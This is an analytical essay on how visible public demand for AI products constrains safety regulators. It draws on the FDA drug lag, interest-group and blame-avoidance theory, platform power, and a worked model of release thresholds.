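# How public demand for AI features constrains safety regulators' room to act

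## What regulators give up when they hold back an AI product

Governments make companies show that some products, most famously medicines, are safe before anyone may sell them, and they pull other products from sale when trouble appears. Since about 2023, authorities in Europe and the United States have also delayed, restricted or removed products built on artificial intelligence (AI), mostly under laws written for other purposes. Each of these decisions takes something away from the people who would have used the product. If enough of them notice and object, the regulator may lose the ability to make such decisions at all. People disagree about whether that would be a loss. Some see public demand as a useful corrective to officials who are too cautious, while others think it gives companies a way to wear down protections that the same public wants.

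### Two errors, and who sees them

Suppose a company wants to launch an AI assistant, already popular abroad, that reads its users' messages, books their travel and pays their bills. A regulator can let it launch now or make the company wait a year for more tests. Nobody yet knows whether the assistant has a serious defect, such as a weakness that lets strangers take it over and empty bank accounts. Letting it launch with such a defect would be a wrongful release, and delaying it if it is sound would be a wrongful refusal. The forgone benefit is what people would have gained from using the assistant during that year. Even a correct refusal usually forgoes some benefit, because a defective assistant can still be useful to most of its users.

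Writers on drug approval call the two errors type I and type II. *The philosophy of pharmaceutical regulation* follows the economist Charles Manski in explaining why a regulator cannot simply avoid both. Early data leave room for either mistake, and waiting for better data brings more certainty but delays access. "Wrongful" here describes the outcome and does not imply blame. Daniel Carpenter and Michael Ting, whose work *When Public Health Goes Wrong* reviews, argue that a drug's later withdrawal over a side effect does not necessarily mean that the regulator erred, if the approval process could not have detected the side effect and the regulator monitored for it properly afterwards.

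Regulators can set the wrong threshold for allowing an AI assistant to launch if they hear about only some of the effects of their decisions. Let B be what users gain from a year with a sound assistant, H the net harm from a year with a defective one, and p the chance of a defect. Launching now is better on average when (1 − p) × B is larger than p × H, which means when p is below B / (B + H). With invented values of 10 for B and 90 for H, regulators should allow the launch if the chance of a defect is under 10%. If the public notices only a tenth of the forgone benefit, and regulators respond to what they hear, they will act as if B were 1. Their threshold will drop to about 1%, and they will refuse many assistants they should allow. If they instead hear about all of the benefit but only a third of the harm, their threshold will rise to 25%, and they will allow assistants they should refuse.

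Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have long held that drug regulators suffer from the first of these distortions. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* argues that when an approved drug makes a child ill, the child appears on television and the officials who approved it are blamed, but when a child dies for lack of a drug still under review, the parents probably never learn that the drug existed. Complaints, lawsuits and medical review therefore tend to correct bad approvals, while bad refusals can last for years without anyone pressing for a change. The essay quotes Henry Miller, a former FDA official whose team was ready to recommend a new form of insulin after four months, at a time when reviews took more than two and a half years on average. His supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign, because such a quick approval would look bad if anything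 went wrong. This is one man's recollection, in an essay that argues against the agency throughout, but the incentive it describes is plausible.

The psychological evidence is less settled than the anecdote suggests. The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished identified lives from statistical ones and expected people to react to them differently. *Gamble for the needy! Does identifiability enhances donation?* lists several experiments that support his prediction, but the studies in *The elusive power of the individual victim* found no reliable difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many in their effects on emotion, helping or support for a policy. Both lines of research mostly concern charity, so they provide little direct evidence about how citizens judge an official who refused a product.

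There is also evidence that regulators face political consequences for refusals the public can see. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 empirical studies. One of them, Carpenter (2002), found that the FDA reviewed drugs faster when the disease had wealthier advocacy groups and more media coverage, with AIDS as the standard example. Carpenter interpreted this to mean that delay does more political damage as public attention grows. The evidence is thin, and ten of the 15 studies looked mainly at the speed of approval, which leaves open whether the pressure led to better or worse decisions.

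### When the product is on sale next door

AI often reverses the usual asymmetry because people can see what they are missing. The assistant in the example is already running in another country, so people can watch others use it, read reviews and keep track of how long they have to wait for it. Medicine has had a similar problem with the drug lag, the delay between a medicine's availability in one country and its approval in another with stricter rules. But patients had to hear of a foreign drug from a doctor or a newspaper, whereas a software company can tell all its customers on the same day which features they will not get.

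The length of a delay can be measured exactly. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a count of delayed model releases by a research organisation that studies AI governance, records that Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while it ranked as the most capable model in the world, although European developers could build on it from the first day. The harm a delay prevents can't be dated this way. If a delayed product is dangerous, its launch abroad will eventually provide evidence of that, but users can recognise a useful feature within minutes, while a harm that is slow or hard to trace to the product may take years to recognise.

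Unlike withholding a product, withdrawing one takes it away from people who already use it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* dates the end of the order to 30 June. People who lost Fable 5 in those weeks already knew from using it what they were missing, without relying on reviews from abroad.

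The economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* that the FDA is too averse to poorly understood risks. If two drugs have the same expected danger, they would have the regulator prefer the less familiar one, because its early use provides information that can benefit a very large number of future patients. The same reasoning favours releasing an AI assistant early, perhaps to a limited group. But the information is useful only if the regulator can act on it, and if the news is bad, that means withdrawing the product. Withdrawal gets harder as a product spreads, and AI products spread fast. In July 2026 OpenAI put its active users at more than a billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). A very large number of people may want to keep a provisionally approved assistant by the time doubts about it are better supported.

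### Who can hold back an AI product

A precautionary rule holds a product back until there is enough evidence that it is safe, even without proof of harm. The term is narrower than the "precautionary principle" of European law and politics, which has no agreed definition. Most experts do not think that the principle in itself requires bans or a reversed burden of proof, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015). For most goods in the EU, consumers and their associations must show that a product on the market is dangerous, with exceptions for medicines, pesticides and food additives, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*. Authorities that take a precautionary measure may shift the burden of proof to the producer, case by case.

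General-purpose AI assistants are not among the exceptions. The EU's AI Act does not require their developers to get approval before launch, and *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. So the example is somewhat unrealistic in giving one authority a clear choice between now and next year. Real regulators each have part of the power, under laws with different purposes.

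| Authority | Law | What it can do | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| National data-protection authorities in Europe | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart | Order a company to limit or stop its use of personal data; impose fines | Privacy |
| European Commission | Digital Markets Act (DMA) | Make the largest platforms open their systems to rivals; impose fines for non-compliance | Competition |
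| European Commission (through its AI Office) and national authorities | AI Act | Demand documentation and risk controls; have a model or system restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Safety and fundamental rights |
| Vehicle regulators | EU type approval; US recall powers and state permits | Refuse approval before sale (EU); force recalls after sale (US); deny or suspend permits for driverless cars (some states) | Physical safety |
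| Medical regulators such as the FDA | Medicine and device law | Refuse to authorise a product for sale | Patient safety |
| US Commerce Department | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it | Require a licence before foreigners get access | National security |

Only the vehicle and medical regulators routinely apply fully precautionary rules, and they already apply them to AI. *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for approval rules for the most advanced general models, notes that the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices containing AI by May 2024. The AI Act is the nearest thing to a general safety law, but much of it has yet to take effect. According to *MARLA* (2026), a paper on how regulators learn under the Act, lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others.

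The well-known cases of Europeans going without a feature therefore fall mostly under privacy or competition law. GovAI found that data protection was the main legal barrier, especially where companies train models on personal data. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, though the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the period studied and no one could yet enforce them. The DMA works more indirectly. According to the European Commission, Article 6(7) requires designated platforms to give other companies the same access to a device's hardware and software features that their own services have. A company that dislikes this condition can withhold the feature from the EU, and each side can then blame the other. This happened in June 2026, when Apple published *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) and, the San Mateo Daily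 Journal reported, a Commission spokesman told reporters that the decision was Apple's alone.

Someone whose new phone lacks a feature has little reason to work out which kind of law is responsible. Markeviciute (2026), writing for Euronews, thought that the Siri delay had turned the DMA from a debate among Brussels insiders into a consumer issue. If users blame "regulation" in general, they may lose patience with safety regulators over decisions that competition or privacy officials made. For the same reason, anger over a missing feature is weak evidence of how the public would receive a safety rule.

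The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic came closest to a safety intervention, since the worry was that people could get around the safeguards and use the models for cyberattacks. But the order rested on export law. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two grounds: section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets the department require a licence where goods might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Both are open to challenge. The department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, and it had said in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not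 an export. A bill then before Congress would have given it power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none. The military-intelligence provision also names particular countries, whereas the order covered foreigners from every country.

### Room to act and legitimacy

A regulator's powers on paper are usually wider than its room to act, meaning the range of decisions it can take before someone overrules it, evades it or strips it of powers. Courts and ministers can overrule it, users can evade it by, for instance, opening an account that appears to be in another country, and legislators can rewrite the statute. That room depends a good deal on deference. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* quotes Vincent Kleinfeld, a Washington lawyer who complained in 1970 that not one judge in a hundred would rule against the FDA once it had warned of a danger. The Commerce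 Department received less deference. Mayer Brown reports that within three weeks of the department's order, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to have it struck down, partly on the ground that the department had exceeded its authority. The plaintiff was a user who had lost a product, and the FDA's critics say a drug regulator almost never faces that kind of opponent.

Deference of this kind rests on legitimacy, meaning public acceptance that a regulator has the right to decide, even among people who dislike a given decision. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, describe three sources of legitimacy, using the EU as their case. Input legitimacy depends on whether citizens took part and whether the government responded to them. Throughput legitimacy depends on procedure, including whether officials answer for what they do, publish their information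 and stay open to outside groups. Output legitimacy comes from results. Scholars often assume that good results can make up for thin participation, and that citizens will put up with poor results from a policy they approved. Good procedure can't make up for thin participation or poor results, though bad procedure can discredit both participation and results.

When a regulator holds back an AI product, its best result is harm that never happened. Nobody can point to such a result, so the regulator has little output legitimacy, while everyone can see the benefit they are missing. If Schmidt and Wood are right, careful procedure will not make up for this lack of legitimacy, and careless procedure will make it worse. Even visible good results may not be enough. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people can reject a system that performs well if they cannot see who made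 a decision, follow the reasons or get a credible review of it. He is writing about AI systems that exercise authority over people, but the point seems to apply to the officials who switch such systems off.

The Commerce order did badly by these standards. The department sent it as a private letter. It had used such letters fairly regularly to stop particular chip sales to China, but never this broadly. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted soon afterwards that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis, and that some people were already speculating that officials had singled the company out. It said that public guidance on the threat, and on what would remove it, could end the speculation. It also said that the department probably had no tool other than one-off private letters, unless the government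 was willing to consider broader safety rules for AI.

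## Political theories of blame, interests and consumer power

The customer that sued the Commerce Department over Anthropic's models had lost something it was using, knew who had taken it away and could pay for lawyers. Few people with a stake in an AI rule have all three advantages. Since the 1960s, economists and political scientists have tried to explain which groups officials hear from and how officials behave when they expect blame. Almost all of this work predates today's AI products, so applying it to them is mostly inference.

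### Who organises and who stays quiet

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson disputed the assumption that people who would all gain from something will join forces to get it. In the dictionary entry *collective action* (2008), Olson gave the example of a farmer who would benefit from a tariff on imported crops. The farmer gets the higher price whether or not he paid dues to the association that lobbied for the tariff, and his dues alone will almost certainly not decide whether it passes. If he and his neighbours care only about their own incomes, none of them will pay. A member who acts alone for the group gets a tenth of the benefit if it has ten identical members, but only a millionth if it has a million.

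Olson saw two ways for a group to get its members to contribute. It can be small enough for them to bargain with one another, or it can use selective incentives, meaning rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributed. Some unions make membership a condition of employment, and professional associations offer their members journals, referrals and insurance. Consumers rarely have either advantage. Olson noted that no major country has most of its consumers in an organisation that works mainly for them. The pattern also appears in Washington, where about half of the nearly 14,000 organised interests in a 2006 directory of representatives were corporations, trade bodies or professional associations and only 4% were public-interest groups, according to *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a Princeton teaching chapter on interest groups.

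AI developers fit the small-group case well. A handful of companies build the most advanced models, and each would keep a large share of the gain from a lighter rule. The largest may lobby even if no other company joins it, and the others would benefit without contributing. Users of an AI assistant are numerous, and each loses only a little from a delay. The people whom a defective assistant would harm are in an even weaker position, because they do not yet know that they will be harmed. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* makes the same observation about future victims of gun violence. Olson's theory therefore predicts that developers will be vocal while both users and potential victims stay quiet. It does not by itself predict a popular revolt against a regulator, which would require somebody to make objecting almost effortless for users.

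James Q. Wilson, a political scientist at Harvard, considered both the costs and the benefits of regulation in a book he edited in 1980. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of the book, sets out Wilson's four types of politics, which depend on whether a rule's costs and its benefits each fall on a few people or on many. The AI examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from Wilson.

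| | A few gain from the rule | Many gain a little from the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A few pay for it | Interest-group politics. Example: a duty on Apple to open its phones to rival AI assistants | Entrepreneurial politics. Example: compulsory safety tests for the few developers of the most advanced models |
| Many pay a little for it | Client politics. Example: a legal shield that protects developers from lawsuits by people their products harm | Majoritarian politics. Example: a tax-funded laboratory that tests AI products for everyone |

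Most AI safety rules fall under entrepreneurial politics. The entrepreneur is the politician or campaigner who has to take up the cause, because the many people who would benefit will not organise themselves. Such a rule is in danger once the entrepreneur moves on, because the companies that pay for it still have reason to oppose it.

But Wilson's table has no obvious place for forgone benefits. A rule that holds back an AI assistant costs its developer a great deal, and it also deprives every would-be user of some benefit. If those users notice, the company gains allies among the people the rule protects. Companies can bring this about deliberately. When Apple decided not to launch its new Siri in the EU, it turned a legal duty on one company into an inconvenience for millions of phone owners. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* criticises Wilson's axes on the related ground that politics partly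 determines who bears the costs and who gains, so the chapter sorts issues by which side has organised. DeLong also passes on a question from the legal scholar Peter Schuck about the common situation in which nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall, as is true of most new AI products.

Wilson thought that groups other than companies could also capture an agency. In a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2013) reproduces, he reasoned that if airlines try to capture the board that regulates them, professors will presumably try to capture the National Science Foundation. Keen users could capture an AI regulator in the same way, without any company paying for it.

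### Losses, blame and the traceable decision

The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. A politician who takes something from one group and gives it to another therefore loses more support than they gain. This leads to blame avoidance, in which officials put escaping blame for losses ahead of claiming credit for gains. They keep awkward questions off the agenda, pass decisions to others, find scapegoats or join whichever side is winning. They may even give up powers that could have made them popular.

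For AI, this implies that an official who fears blame will be strict about approving products but slow to withdraw them. People suffer a loss when an assistant empties their bank accounts, and also when a regulator withdraws an assistant they find useful. If an assistant never launches, they only miss a gain. Foreign launches blur this distinction, because people who see others using a product may feel that someone has taken it from them. Experiments would be needed to show how strongly they feel this, and whether they judge a harmful omission more leniently than a harmful act.

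Voters may punish losses less than officials fear. Governments that cut welfare benefits, long a standard example of a politically dangerous policy, do not seem to suffer systematic punishment at elections, according to *Blame avoidance, electoral punishment and the perceptions of risk* (Wenzelburger, 2014). This does not quite refute Weaver, because governments may make only the cuts they can hide. And a regulator who wrongly expects a backlash will still act on that expectation. Deflecting blame also may not work very well. In experiments summarised by PoliSciData, David Miller and Andrew Reeves found that citizens thought better of executives who accepted responsibility in a crisis than of those who deflected it. It is doubtful whether this holds for the head of a technical agency, whom few voters could name.

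Voters can blame only someone they can connect with the loss. Douglas Arnold's 1990 book on the US Congress asked how legislators manage to pass laws that help the general public at the expense of organised groups. Wikisum's *Arnold*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, lists four things that make citizens notice a policy's effects. The effect has to look large, and people judge size in relative terms, which is why a proposal to tax gasoline at ten cents a gallon caused an outcry. People also pay more attention to effects that come early and to effects concentrated in one place. Finally, there has to be an instigator, an articulate complainer such as the consumer advocate Ralph Nader.

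A missing AI feature meets all of these conditions well, since a whole country goes without it from launch day and the company can readily act as the instigator. A slow harm, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, meets them poorly, because it appears late and its victims may never meet each other. Some AI harms are as conspicuous as any missing feature, though. If a driverless car kills a pedestrian on a city street, everyone knows where and when it happened. Vehicle regulators should therefore feel more pressure to be careful than regulators of AI assistants.

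Traceability also requires a path from the effect back to a decision and the person who made it. Legislators who want to pass something unpopular can cut that path, for instance by hiding a pay rise for themselves in a larger bill. The law can also create or remove a path unintentionally. When the FDA approves a drug, an official signs a document, and if the drug turns out to be dangerous, reporters will find the signature. No official signs anything before a company launches a general-purpose assistant. If the assistant does harm, people will blame its developer, whereas if an authority holds it back, the authority's name is on the order. This alone could reverse the incentive that the FDA's critics complain about, making wrongful refusals more dangerous for an AI regulator's career than wrongful releases. *The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives* uses two survey experiments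 to test Arnold's claim, on which this inference rests, and notes how little empirical attention the claim has had.

Christopher Hood described blame in 2011 as a contest between people who assign it and people who try to avoid it. Officials can change how they present events, using excuses, spin or a well-timed apology. They can change who is formally responsible for the decision. Or they can change the policy itself, by following fixed routines or avoiding whatever attracts blame.

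When Apple and the Commission blamed each other for the missing Siri, they were competing over how the public saw the matter, and phone owners could not easily tell how much each was responsible. Legislators who want AI rules without the complaints can reorganise, giving the decisions to an independent agency and then criticising it. An agency that takes the blame can protect itself with routine, for example by publishing a test and withdrawing any model that fails it, so that no official has to choose. It can also leave an application pending, which delays a product as effectively as a refusal but gives the product's supporters no decision to attack.

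### How reliance turns into deference

Some companies have turned consumers, whom Olson considered too scattered to matter, into a political force. Culpepper and Thelen (2020), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, call the result platform power, the deference that policymakers show a company because so many consumers rely on it. Only companies that have reached a large scale have this power, but not all of them do. Customers depended on U.S. Steel but felt no affection for it, while they love Lego but could live without it. Consumers both depend on Amazon and Google and feel affection for them, and they stay connected to these companies through the phones they carry.

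Someone who depends on an electricity monopoly wants the government to keep its prices down, whereas an Amazon customer is more likely to see the government as a threat to a convenience. The company need not do anything to deter regulation, because legislators can foresee being blamed for ending next-day delivery. Businesses also have other sources of influence, including lobbying and the threat to move jobs elsewhere. But Google and Facebook employ relatively few people, and nobody expects them to stop investing in their platforms because of a new rule, so legislators fear the voters rather than a loss of jobs or investment.

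Deference of this kind is hard to prove because it consists largely of proposals that nobody makes. Culpepper and Thelen rely on signs that people like and trust the companies. In a 2018 international survey by the public relations firm Edelman, 74% trusted the technology sector to do what is right, and no other industry scored above 62%. In a Pew survey of the same year, 56% of Americans wanted technology companies to restrict false information online even if this limited freedom of information, while 39% wanted the government to do so. These figures, now eight years old, show goodwill but do not show that any politician gave way because of it.

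When deference fails, a company can call on its users directly. Uber, the ride-hailing company, often responded to proposals it opposed in American cities by adding a tab to its app with a button that sent riders' disapproval to the city government. The button dealt with Olson's problem by letting riders take part in a few seconds, and it let Uber choose the message they sent. In 2017 Uber added to its terms that it might use the information it collected to inform users about elections, ballots and other political processes affecting its services. In California it went further and threatened to leave the state unless voters passed Proposition 22, a ballot measure that would keep its drivers from getting the rights of employees. Thelen told Good Authority, a political science website, that such companies dare officials to alienate their own constituents.

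Most businesses prefer to deal with regulators in private, but platform companies sometimes prefer a public fight because they expect to win. Amazon put millions of dollars into a California referendum against a sales tax on online purchases, and dropped it when legislators agreed to delay collection by a year.

Facebook lost a fight of this kind in India. In 2015 it proposed to give Indians free access to a limited set of internet services, later named Free Basics, and spent $45 million promoting it. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the scheme in a newspaper article. A loose coalition of technology workers and other young professionals opposed it because it favoured some websites over others. Both sides urged the public to write to the telecommunications regulator. The regulator complained that Facebook had sent template responses instead of answers to the regulator's questions,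 and had claimed to speak for its users without their consent. It said the company was turning the consultation into "a crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll", and in February 2016 it ruled against Facebook. Culpepper and Thelen think the case shows the advantage of a body that does not face voters. But the scheme also faced energetic volunteer opposition, a kind that Olson thought was usually of no practical importance, so it is hard to say how much the regulator's independence contributed.

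Platform power weakens when people stop thinking of themselves as customers. This can happen when users' interests visibly diverge from the company's, as in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting data through the big platforms. The outrage helped to strengthen the GDPR, which was then before the European Parliament. People may also stop thinking as customers when an issue reminds them that they are citizens with a stake in how the country runs. Culpepper and Thelen cite an experiment in Japan in which reminding people of their role as consumers raised support for free trade by up to 9%.

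Denmark is their best example of people coming to think as citizens rather than consumers. Taxi companies there drew attention to possible tax evasion by Uber drivers, and the country's largest union hired a public relations firm to make comic films about "Poul Uberman", who praises his cheap rides until colleagues, or his mother-in-law in her nursing home, show him what happens to public services when people do not pay tax. The films had more than 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people. The tax argument might have worked elsewhere, but somebody had to pay for the films, so appealing to people as citizens depends on organisation just as much as appealing to them as consumers does. Thelen told Good Authority that American unions are too weak to run such a campaign, and that in countries with stronger unions many consumers are also union members.

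Where the users vote also matters. City governments have restricted Airbnb, the home-rental service, more than Uber, because Airbnb's customers are visitors and the people who complain about it are residents. Airbnb responded by taking its case to the EU, where it could claim to speak for travellers across Europe. Culpepper and Thelen expect courts and competition authorities to resist platforms better than parliaments do. A summary by the Blavatnik School of Government, where Culpepper teaches, presents this as something their data show. In the article, however, they write that platform power is too recent for them to test their propositions systematically, and they offer the cases as illustrations. They also doubt that angry consumers can restrain the companies for long, since the anger after Snowden's disclosures faded.

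AI assistants resemble Uber more than Airbnb in that their users are local voters wherever they operate. But reliance takes time to grow, so a developer gains little platform power from a product that an authority withholds before it has local users. By the time a product is withdrawn, millions of people may rely on it for their daily work. Apple's position in the Siri dispute was in between, because a great many people in the EU depended on the phones the new assistant was meant for, although nobody there depended on the assistant itself. A start-up with an equally good assistant and no other products would have had fewer people to call on for support.

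Whether this kind of pressure is healthy depends on what the regulator can learn from a protest. Culpepper and Thelen stress that platforms often get their way because the public wants the same thing. If a regulator has underestimated how useful an assistant is, it can learn this from users' complaints. Culpepper and Thelen also raise the possibility that people come to prefer what suits a powerful company, against their own material interests. A tap on a protest button is weak evidence for either interpretation, because it shows that the person wants the service but not whether they would accept the disputed safeguard if they could keep the service too.

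### A regulator with a reputation to keep

Daniel Carpenter studies the FDA, an agency that often says no and has kept its power to do so. He argues that a regulator's power depends on what its audiences believe about it. Those audiences include legislators, scientists, doctors, companies and patients, and they look for different things, such as scientific skill, concern for the vulnerable or fair procedure. Judges defer to an agency with a strong reputation, and companies follow its hints. The agency will therefore guard its reputation, sometimes in ways that harm the people it serves. Reputation differs from the absence of blame because an agency can build it through successes that people remember.

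Agencies differ in what damages their reputations. Wilson observed, according to DeLong, that for FDA officials a catastrophe is another thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects, or the approval of something even slightly carcinogenic. They do not count the deaths of patients whom an unapproved drug might have saved. For the board that regulated American airlines, the catastrophe was the bankruptcy of a major carrier rather than passengers' losses from high fares. Ridicule is almost as damaging. The US workplace safety agency got into more trouble for requiring split toilet seats, and for warning farmers that manure is slippery, than for any of its more important actions. Wilson thought that outsiders often mistook "defensive, threat-avoiding, scandal minimizing instincts" for empire-building. AI authorities are too new for anyone to know what they will come to fear, but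 it could be letting through a harmful product or keeping a popular feature from a whole continent.

Carpenter also built a mathematical model in which approval is a decision about when to stop waiting. The regulator starts with a rough estimate of how dangerous a drug is and revises it as evidence comes in. Later results usually change the estimate less than early ones because more evidence has already accumulated. Waiting leaves the regulator free to approve or reject the drug later, while approval is hard to reverse because withdrawing a drug publicly exposes a mistake. But waiting also brings complaints from patients, companies and the press, and the pressure is greater when patients are well organised. The regulator approves the drug once its estimated danger is low enough that another month of evidence is not worth another month of complaints.

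In Carpenter's model, the first companies to enter a market do better even though the regulator is not trying to help them, which can look like favouritism. When a disease has no treatment, pressure for the first drug is intense and the regulator approves it early. By the time a fifth similar drug arrives, most patients already have a treatment and few people will protest at a delay. If Carpenter is right, the first AI assistant of its kind should get past regulators more easily than its imitators. His data on FDA approval times are consistent with the part of the model that concerns organised patients, but they cover only drugs.

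AI products differ from drugs in ways that affect the model. Developers revise them constantly, so evidence about one version may not hold for the next. They are also technically easy to withdraw. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone at short notice, whereas a drug maker has to retrieve packets from pharmacies and homes. The obstacle to withdrawing an AI product is its users' reaction.

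### A worked example

With the invented values of 10 for the benefit B and 90 for the harm H, releasing the AI assistant was worthwhile while p, the chance of a defect, stayed below 10%. Now suppose that the official weights each outcome by the blame it brings. If w is the weight on forgone benefits relative to harms, the official will release the assistant when

(1 − p) × w × B > p × H, that is, when p < wB / (wB + H).

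With a weight of one tenth, the threshold is again about 1%. With a weight of 3, it is again 25%, because tripling the benefits has the same effect as hearing about only a third of the harm. The official accepts odds of a defect up to w × B / H, so tripling the weight triples the highest odds the official accepts, from 1:9 to 1:3.

Both distortions lead to wrong decisions. An assistant with a 5% chance of a defect brings an average net gain of 5 (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90), but an official who gives forgone benefits a tenth of their weight will refuse it. An assistant with a 20% chance of a defect brings an average net loss of 10, but an official who gives forgone benefits triple weight will release it.

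The value of w rises when a company can reach its users and give them a button to press, when a launch abroad shows people what they are missing, and above all when existing users would lose the product. It falls after a disaster or when a law requires an official to sign every release. Campaigners can also lower it by persuading people to think about children's safety or public services instead of convenience. An agency that passes responsibility to someone else reduces both kinds of blame, and the effect on w depends on which kind it reduces more.

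The disagreement over public demand is largely about where w starts. People who see demand as a corrective believe that officials start near one tenth, as the FDA's critics say, and that pressure from users moves them towards 1. People who see it as harmful believe that AI officials already start at 1 or above, because no official signs off on a release, and that the same pressure moves them towards 3. Both views could be right, but about different agencies. It would help to measure w for a particular authority before deciding whether the pressure on it is too strong or too weak.

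In the formula, the regulator can only allow or refuse release for a whole year, but Carpenter's regulator can also wait. Suppose a three-month test would detect any defect with certainty. Waiting for the result loses a quarter of the year's benefit if the assistant is sound and avoids all the harm if it is not. Immediate release is then better only if p is below (wB / 4) / (wB / 4 + H).

| Weight on forgone benefits (w) | Release beats a year's refusal if p is below | Release now beats a three-month test if p is below |
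|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 10% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 25% | 7.7% |

An unbiased official should therefore wait three months before releasing an assistant that has a 5% chance of a defect, even though releasing it at once would be better than refusing it for a year. Under triple weight, the official would release it immediately. A real test would miss some defects and raise false alarms, which makes waiting less attractive than it looks here.

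Regulators can also learn from a product's use. Suppose there is no test, but three months on the market will reveal any defect, and the authority then withdraws any defective product. The harm falls from 90 to 22.5, and with w at 1 the threshold for release rises to 10 / 32.5, or about 31%. This supports conditional approval, which means early permission tied to limits or monitoring, but the benefit depends on the withdrawal happening. If public pressure blocks it half the time, the expected harm is 56.25 and the threshold drops to about 15%. If pressure always blocks it, the threshold returns to 10%. An authority that cannot withdraw a popular product has good reason to be stricter about approving it, so users who block a withdrawal may delay the next launch.

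Withdrawal does not help with irreversible harm. Nobody can recall medical records that an assistant has leaked, so a threshold based on a quarter of the harm would be far too high. With very large harms, the averages also become unreliable. If H were 9,990, the threshold would be 0.1%, and nobody can estimate the chance of a defect in a new AI system that precisely. Officials would have to rely on judgement, which blame could easily influence.

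The example also treats p as fixed, although developers help determine it. A company that expects a lenient regulator may spend less on testing, which makes its products more dangerous, so the lenient threshold is no longer right. An average also doesn't show how benefits and harms are distributed. If users get the benefit while strangers suffer the harm, for instance because criminals use the assistant to defraud people who never installed it, the users' enthusiasm is weak evidence of whether release is worthwhile.

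### What would count as evidence

These theories make predictions that researchers could check against AI decisions:

- Authorities will reverse or soften the withdrawal of a widely used AI product more often than the delay of an equally risky product that few people have tried. If they give way equally often, reliance matters less than Culpepper and Thelen think.
- Where an official must approve a product before launch, similar AI products will wait longer than where authorities can act only afterwards, even when the evidence of danger is the same.
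- Campaigns that recruit users through an app will change more votes in legislatures than rulings by courts or independent agencies.
- Support for a company will fall when a dispute turns from convenience to privacy, children or public services, and will fall furthest where a union or another organised group pays to make that argument.
- The first AI product to meet a need will clear review faster than close substitutes that arrive later with equally good evidence.

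## The drug lag and the American drug regulator

No AI authority has been refusing products for long enough to test these predictions, but the FDA has been refusing drugs since 1938. It has faced anger both over drugs it approved and over drugs it held back, and researchers have tried to work out which kind of mistake did more harm. Its officials sign their approvals, so the theory of traceability implies that they would lean towards refusing. They seem to have done so for about 25 years after 1962, until people with AIDS made refusals as easy to trace as approvals.

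### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

Under the 1938 drug law, a manufacturer sent the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it after sixty days unless the agency objected. The agency could not demand evidence that the drug worked. The political scientist David Seidman adds in his 1977 account, *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, that practically nobody supervised tests on patients. A company could send an unapproved drug as "investigational" to doctors, who did not have to tell their patients that it was experimental.

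The sedative thalidomide harmed thousands of babies before birth, mostly in Europe. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept it off the market because she thought the manufacturer had not tested it properly, and President Kennedy gave her a medal for it. But the drug had already reached patients through the investigational loophole. Seidman reports that 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5 million tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients, of whom 624 were reported to be pregnant. Ten deformed babies were born to women who had taken these tablets early in pregnancy.

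Unusually, Americans could see the harm their regulator had prevented, because other countries had released the drug. A launch abroad can therefore help a cautious regulator as well as embarrass one, if the harm appears quickly and people can trace it to the product. The birth defects were rare and striking enough to meet both conditions.

Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments. Companies now needed the FDA's permission and the patients' consent before testing a drug on people. To sell the drug, they had to supply "substantial evidence" of its effectiveness from well-controlled studies. In *Regulation and Drug Development*, a book critical of the new system, Wardell and Lasagna judged that the law would almost certainly not have passed without thalidomide.

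A drug's safety is hard to separate from its efficacy, because any drug strong enough to be useful does some harm, and whether that harm is acceptable depends on what the drug achieves. Critics have always found the efficacy requirement an odd response to thalidomide, which did sedate people but was unsafe. But an FDA lawyer told Seidman that thalidomide would be on sale if it cured leukaemia. In 2006 the agency did approve it for multiple myeloma, another blood cancer, with strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women.

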